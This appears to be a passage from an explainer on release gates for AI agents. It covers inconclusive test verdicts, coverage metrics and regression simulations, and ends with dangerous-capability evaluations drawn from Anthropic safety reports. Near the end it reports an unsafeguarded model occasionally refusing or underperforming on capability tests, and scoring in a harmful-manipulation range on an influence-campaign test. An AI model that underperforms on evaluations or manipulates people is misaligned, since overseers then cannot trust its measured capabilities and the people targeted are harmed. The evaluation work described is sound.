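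Agent tests have the same weakness, because more runs cannot correct a biased evaluator. If a judge model wrongly fails 6% of good runs and never passes a bad one, an agent with a true pass rate of 0.90 is usually inconclusive after 200 runs but fails after enough runs. Before paying for thousands more, the shop should have people label a sample of its existing runs, or have the judge score a set of conversations known to be good. If the judge rejects a noticeable share of the good ones, the shop should fix the judge first.

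## What to do with a suite verdict: release, block or review

A suite verdict describes the evidence about an agent. Whether to release the agent also depends on what would happen if that evidence were misleading. Suppose the online shop's support agent passes 19 scenarios and is inconclusive on refunds. The shop can reasonably release it to ten employees who will try it out and approve every refund themselves, but should wait before letting it pay refunds to thousands of customers with nobody checking. The shop should record the verdict as inconclusive in both cases. If it writes "pass" because the trial with employees is harmless, someone may later rely on that pass for the public launch.

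### A gate that also checks coverage

Bhardwaj defines a release gate with three decisions:

- **Deploy** if the suite passes and its coverage reaches a chosen minimum.
- **Block** if the suite fails.
- **Manual review** if the suite is inconclusive or its coverage is below the minimum.

A failed suite with low coverage meets both of the last two conditions. Blocking the release is the sensible choice, because a failure on refunds still counts no matter how much else is untested.

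The coverage condition guards against a suite that passes because it tests very little. Overall coverage is the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) of five measures, each between 0 and 1. These measure how well the tests cover the agent's tools, the sequences of actions it takes, the distinct states it reaches, extreme values of the tools' inputs, and the language models it is meant to run on. A zero in any measure rules out an automatic release, but overall coverage can stay high despite smaller gaps. If the tests use only three of the agent's ten tools and the other four measures are close to 1, overall coverage is still about 0.79. A separate minimum for each measure would be safer.

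Two of the measures also depend on guesses. The state measure is 1 − e^(−k/λ), where k is the number of distinct states the tests reached and λ is a scale the team sets based on how many states it expects. If the tests reach 100 states, the measure is 0.86 when λ is 50 and 0.39 when λ is 200, so the team should fix λ before testing.

The path measure divides the number of distinct action sequences seen by an estimate of how many exist. That estimate grows when many sequences have appeared only once. Suppose the tests have found 20 sequences, four of which appeared once and four twice. The estimated total is 20 + 4² ÷ (2 × 4) = 22, and the measure is 0.91. If the next run reveals a new sequence, the estimate rises to about 24.1 and the measure falls to 0.87. One extra run can therefore move an agent from release to review. This is defensible because a new sequence suggests that others remain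 unseen, but it will puzzle a team that expects coverage only to rise.

### What a build system does with three decisions

Many teams use a *build system* to test and release each new version automatically. Every program the build system runs returns a number, called an exit code, when it finishes. Bhardwaj's tool returns 0 for deploy, 1 for block and 2 for manual review.

Build systems normally treat any exit code other than 0 as a failure, so an inconclusive suite stops the release. For the shop, this would block nearly every version with a true pass rate of 0.90, because its 200-run tests almost always leave such a suite inconclusive. Developers who repeatedly see good versions blocked will soon look for a way around the gate.

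Bhardwaj notes that a team can configure code 2 as a warning. But if the warning only adds a message to the log, the release goes ahead and the inconclusive verdict has the same effect as a pass. To get a review, the team needs a step that detects code 2 and holds the release until a named person approves or rejects it.

That step also has to check which program produced the exit code. Bhardwaj's tool extends pytest, a common Python test program, and pytest itself returns 2 when something interrupts the tests. A script that checks only the number could send an interrupted run to a reviewer as an inconclusive result. The shop can avoid this by having the gate write its decision to a file and treating a missing file as a fault.

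### A gate with no route from missing evidence to release

The gate that Zeloni and colleagues built for systems that answer questions from company documents has a fourth outcome, "not evaluable". The gate first gives each test item, meaning one question and the system's answer to it, a decision:

1. **Not evaluable** if no check returned a result.
2. **Block** if a check with the "block" setting failed, or any check on the fixed critical list.
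3. **Manual review** if any other check failed, apart from those the team only observes.
4. **Promote** otherwise.

One blocked item blocks the version. If no item was evaluable, the version is not evaluable. Otherwise, a person reviews the version if at least one item needs review or was not evaluable. The version goes straight to release only if every item is marked "promote". An empty suite is not evaluable, whereas it would pass under Bhardwaj's definition.

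Unusable output from a judge model counts as a failure of the check itself and leads to review. If a judge returned 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, lowering the score to 1 would turn the judge's fault into a confident pass, while recording it as 0 would make it look as if the tested system had earned the lowest possible score.

Zeloni and colleagues conclude that missing evidence can never lead to a release. That holds only if every check that fails to run leaves a record. The formula uses only the results that exist, so if the check for leaked personal data never starts and writes nothing, an item can still get "promote" from its other checks. The safeguard rules in their system do record a result even when they time out. A team that copies the formula should also compare the results with a list of the checks each item requires.

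The gate also requires a review even if only one check fails on one item. Suppose a suite has general, specialist and critical questions in a 5:3:2 mix, and 90%, 85% and 80% of them pass, respectively. The chance that all items pass is about 5% with 20 items and less than 0.1% with 50, so nearly every version goes to a person. Zeloni and colleagues want this because their consultants have to sign and defend each decision. It would not suit a team that releases several versions a day.

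### How often a worse version gets through

The gate also includes a statistical comparison with the previous version, which can add a review or a block but cannot cancel one. For each category of question, the comparison starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely, then updates those probabilities with the results. It then calculates the probability that the new version's overall pass rate is more than three percentage points below the old one's. If this probability is at least 80%, the comparison blocks the new version. In the stricter of two published settings, a probability of at least 40% triggers a review.

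Zeloni and colleagues tested this comparison on simulated results, with the same mix of questions and pass rates as above. They used suites of 20 to 200 items and repeated each setting 1,000 times. The new version was five points worse in every category, unchanged, or five points better. For contrast, a naive gate promoted any version whose observed pass rate was no more than three points below the old one's. These are the results for the smallest and largest suites:

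| True change | Items | Naive gate promotes | AGO promotes | AGO reviews | AGO blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 47.3% | 19.7% |
| 5 points worse | 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| None | 20 | 59.7% | 51.4% | 38.3% | 10.3% |
| None | 200 | 82.1% | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 points better | 20 | 76.7% | 71.5% | 24.4% | 4.1% |
| 5 points better | 200 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

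Across all suite sizes, the gate promoted 22.2% to 35.1% of the worse versions, compared with 29.3% to 41.8% for the naive gate. But it also blocked or sent to review 23.8% to 48.6% of the unchanged versions.

Both gates miss so many regressions because the suites are small. With 200 items per version, the observed difference between two versions has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a true drop of five points is often measured as a drop of less than three. The AGO comparison would need roughly 1,300 items per version to promote no more than 5% of the worse versions.

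The statistical gate's advantage over the naive gate comes from its stricter cut-off. With a review cut-off of 50%, it promotes a version if the probability of a drop of more than three points is below 50%, which is almost the same as the naive gate's condition. At that cut-off, it promoted 29.8% to 43.9% of the worse versions, no better than the naive gate. With 200 items, a naive gate that tolerated a two-point drop would promote about 22% of the worse versions and 75% of the unchanged ones, nearly the same as the stricter AGO setting. A reviewer can still use the probability to see how strong the evidence of a drop is.

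The simulation tests only the statistical comparison. The full gate would send most of these versions to a person anyway because individual items failed, so the gate's safety depends mainly on how well people review them.

### What a release record can show

A simulation has the advantage that the right answer is known. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, instead reports how a gate behaved during four weeks of development of a marketing assistant made up of eight agents. The gate sets a threshold for each of five measures:

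| Measure | Required |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a problem | at least 80% |
| Research conversations in which the assistant keeps the context | at least 90% |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% |
| Answers that cite a source when they need one | at least 80% |
| Response time that 95% of answers stay within | under 15 seconds |

A version gets "promote" if it meets all five thresholds. It gets "rollback" if any measure misses its threshold badly, for example by falling below 70% of the required value, and "hold" in between. This resembles the worst-verdict rule, except that "hold" replaces "inconclusive" and means that the version narrowly missed a threshold, however strong or weak the evidence is. The gate uses no confidence intervals, so 80% from ten tests counts the same as 80% from a thousand.

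In 38 evaluations, the gate promoted 36 versions, rolled back two and held none. The rollbacks came in the first two evaluations, in which only 50% of the answers that needed a source cited one. Maiorano then removed one measure at a time to see which affected the decisions. The gate would have promoted all 38 without the citation measure, but removing the safety measure would not have changed any decision.

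This record shows that the gate can detect a large fault, but not how often it misses a smaller one. The only known severe failures are those the citation measure identified, so removing that measure predictably lets them through. Maiorano also reports that no promoted version led to a rollback, but the assistant had not yet reached outside customers, and later versions were evaluated with the same gate.

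In 34 of the 36 promoted evaluations, between 96% and 98% of safety tests passed, so at least one failed each time. That may be acceptable if the failures were on borderline questions, but a reviewer would want to know which tests failed.

Maiorano also compared the gate's judgements with those of two people, who judged 60 answers without seeing its results. One agreed with the gate on 67% of the answers and the other on 63%. After correcting for agreement by chance, the figures were 0.17 and 0.00, where 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement arose because 16 of the gate's 20 rejections were for slow responses, which a person reading the text cannot see. A judge model also rejected nine of the 40 answers the gate had accepted, for faults its measures had missed, such as cut-off text and invented product features.

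The published pseudocode needs correcting before reuse. It treats a low value as bad for every measure, including response time, where lower is better, so it would roll back a version for answering in eight seconds.

### Who has to prove what

Counting an inconclusive suite as a fail puts the burden of proof on the developers, who have to show that the agent is good enough, whereas counting it as a pass leaves the testers to show that it is not.

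Counting an inconclusive verdict as a pass gives a team that wants to release an incentive to test less. If the support agent's true pass rate on refunds is 0.80, it avoids a fail verdict 88% of the time with ten runs but only 47% with 200. Counting an inconclusive verdict as a fail removes this incentive but blocks good agents, unless the shop pays for enough runs to let them pass.

The best choice depends on the costs and on how likely the agent is to be bad. Suppose the other 19 scenarios pass and only refunds are inconclusive. From experience, the shop expects one version in ten to be bad on refunds, with a true pass rate of 0.80, and the rest to be good, with a true pass rate of 0.90. Releasing a bad agent costs $100,000, blocking a good one costs $5,000 in delays, and a review costs $1,000. The table gives the average cost of each policy for three results. The fallible reviewer approves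 20% of bad agents and blocks 10% of good ones.

| Successes in 200 runs | Chance the agent is bad | Count as pass | Count as fail | Perfect reviewer | Fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 | 0.04% | $40 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| 170 | 19% | $19,400 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $5,300 |
| 162 | 99.4% | $99,400 | $30 | $1,000 | $20,900 |

All three results are inconclusive, but the shop's cheapest choice is to release the first agent and block the third. It could not have worked this out from the verdict alone. A 200-run test is inconclusive 44% of the time for the good agent and 47% of the time for the bad one, so an inconclusive result hardly changes the odds that an agent is good. A reviewer therefore needs the counts as well as the verdict.

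In the middle row, the best choice depends on how reliable the reviewer is. With a perfect reviewer, review is the cheapest policy whenever the chance of a bad agent is between 1% and 80%. With the fallible reviewer, that range shrinks to between about 2% and 14%, and above about 14% the shop should block the agent. Reviewers do better when they can get new information, for example by ordering more runs or reading the failed conversations. They can also approve a smaller release, such as letting the agent handle only refunds under $20.

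The chances in the table are less certain than they look, because real agents can have any pass rate, including 0.84 or 0.86. A shop that releases agents on inconclusive results also gives up the 2.5% limit on false passes. A shop that wants to use such a table should choose the costs and cut-offs before the test.

Zeloni and colleagues use a simpler version of this argument to justify leaning towards review. For them, an unnecessary review takes some of a consultant's time, while an unnoticed regression causes an incident at a client.

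### Ruling out a dangerous capability

When a test checks for a dangerous capability, such as helping with part of the work of making a biological weapon, a successful run is evidence that the model has the capability. The threshold is therefore a maximum, and the developer can rule the capability out only if the whole confidence interval lies below it. If the result is inconclusive, the model may still have the capability.

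The potential harm is large enough to justify caution even when the capability is unlikely. If a catastrophe would cost 10,000 times as much as the safeguards that prevent it, the safeguards are worthwhile when the chance of needing them exceeds 1 in 10,000. A few hundred test runs are rarely enough to establish that the chance is lower than that.

Anthropic had to act on an inconclusive result in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger protections for a model that reached a defined capability threshold, and also for a model that Anthropic had not yet determined was far enough below it. This put the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stronger level, called ASL-3. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model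 would help people with a basic scientific education develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it had not established that the model could do so either.

If a developer has suitable safeguards, it can release a model with them instead of releasing it as it is or blocking it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections, which included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model and classifiers that check requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in real time. The classifiers need extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

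The same problem has arisen at two levels with more recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. It distinguishes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

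The evidence on CB-1 was mixed. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 benchmark for notable performance. It scored 0.58 on a virology test where experts averaged 0.22. On a fourth test, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, far short of the level for even low concern. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross the threshold and applied the protections as if it did.

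Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2. No expert who tested it rated its help as equal to that of a world-leading specialist, and reviewers found that it rarely produced new ideas and made errors that took expertise to notice. In a less reassuring exercise, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the two teams with a plant-disease specialist from the three without one. Five teams are too few to show that specialist knowledge no longer matters, but the result gives little support for ruling that out. Anthropic's decision was more cautious than its verdict, because it kept the extra biology safeguards it had used for the previous model.

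Ruling out a capability also requires the model to seriously attempt the task. A model that refuses a harmful task gets the same low score as one that cannot do it. For several of these tests, Anthropic therefore used an earlier version of the model without the safety training that leads to refusals. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic does not think this changed its conclusions.

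In a test of running online influence campaigns, the version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appears too easy to distinguish between strong models and the targets were simulated people. Given these limitations, the result doesn't show whether the model could manipulate real people. If the burden of proof is on the developer, such a result should count against the model until a better test is available.

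The exact verdict matters less once strong safeguards are in place. Anthropic notes that it may then spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold. It can also make different release decisions for different users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use the version with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial research in these fields can apply for the other. This helps researchers whom the safeguards would otherwise hold up, but everyone else will still have some harmless requests blocked.
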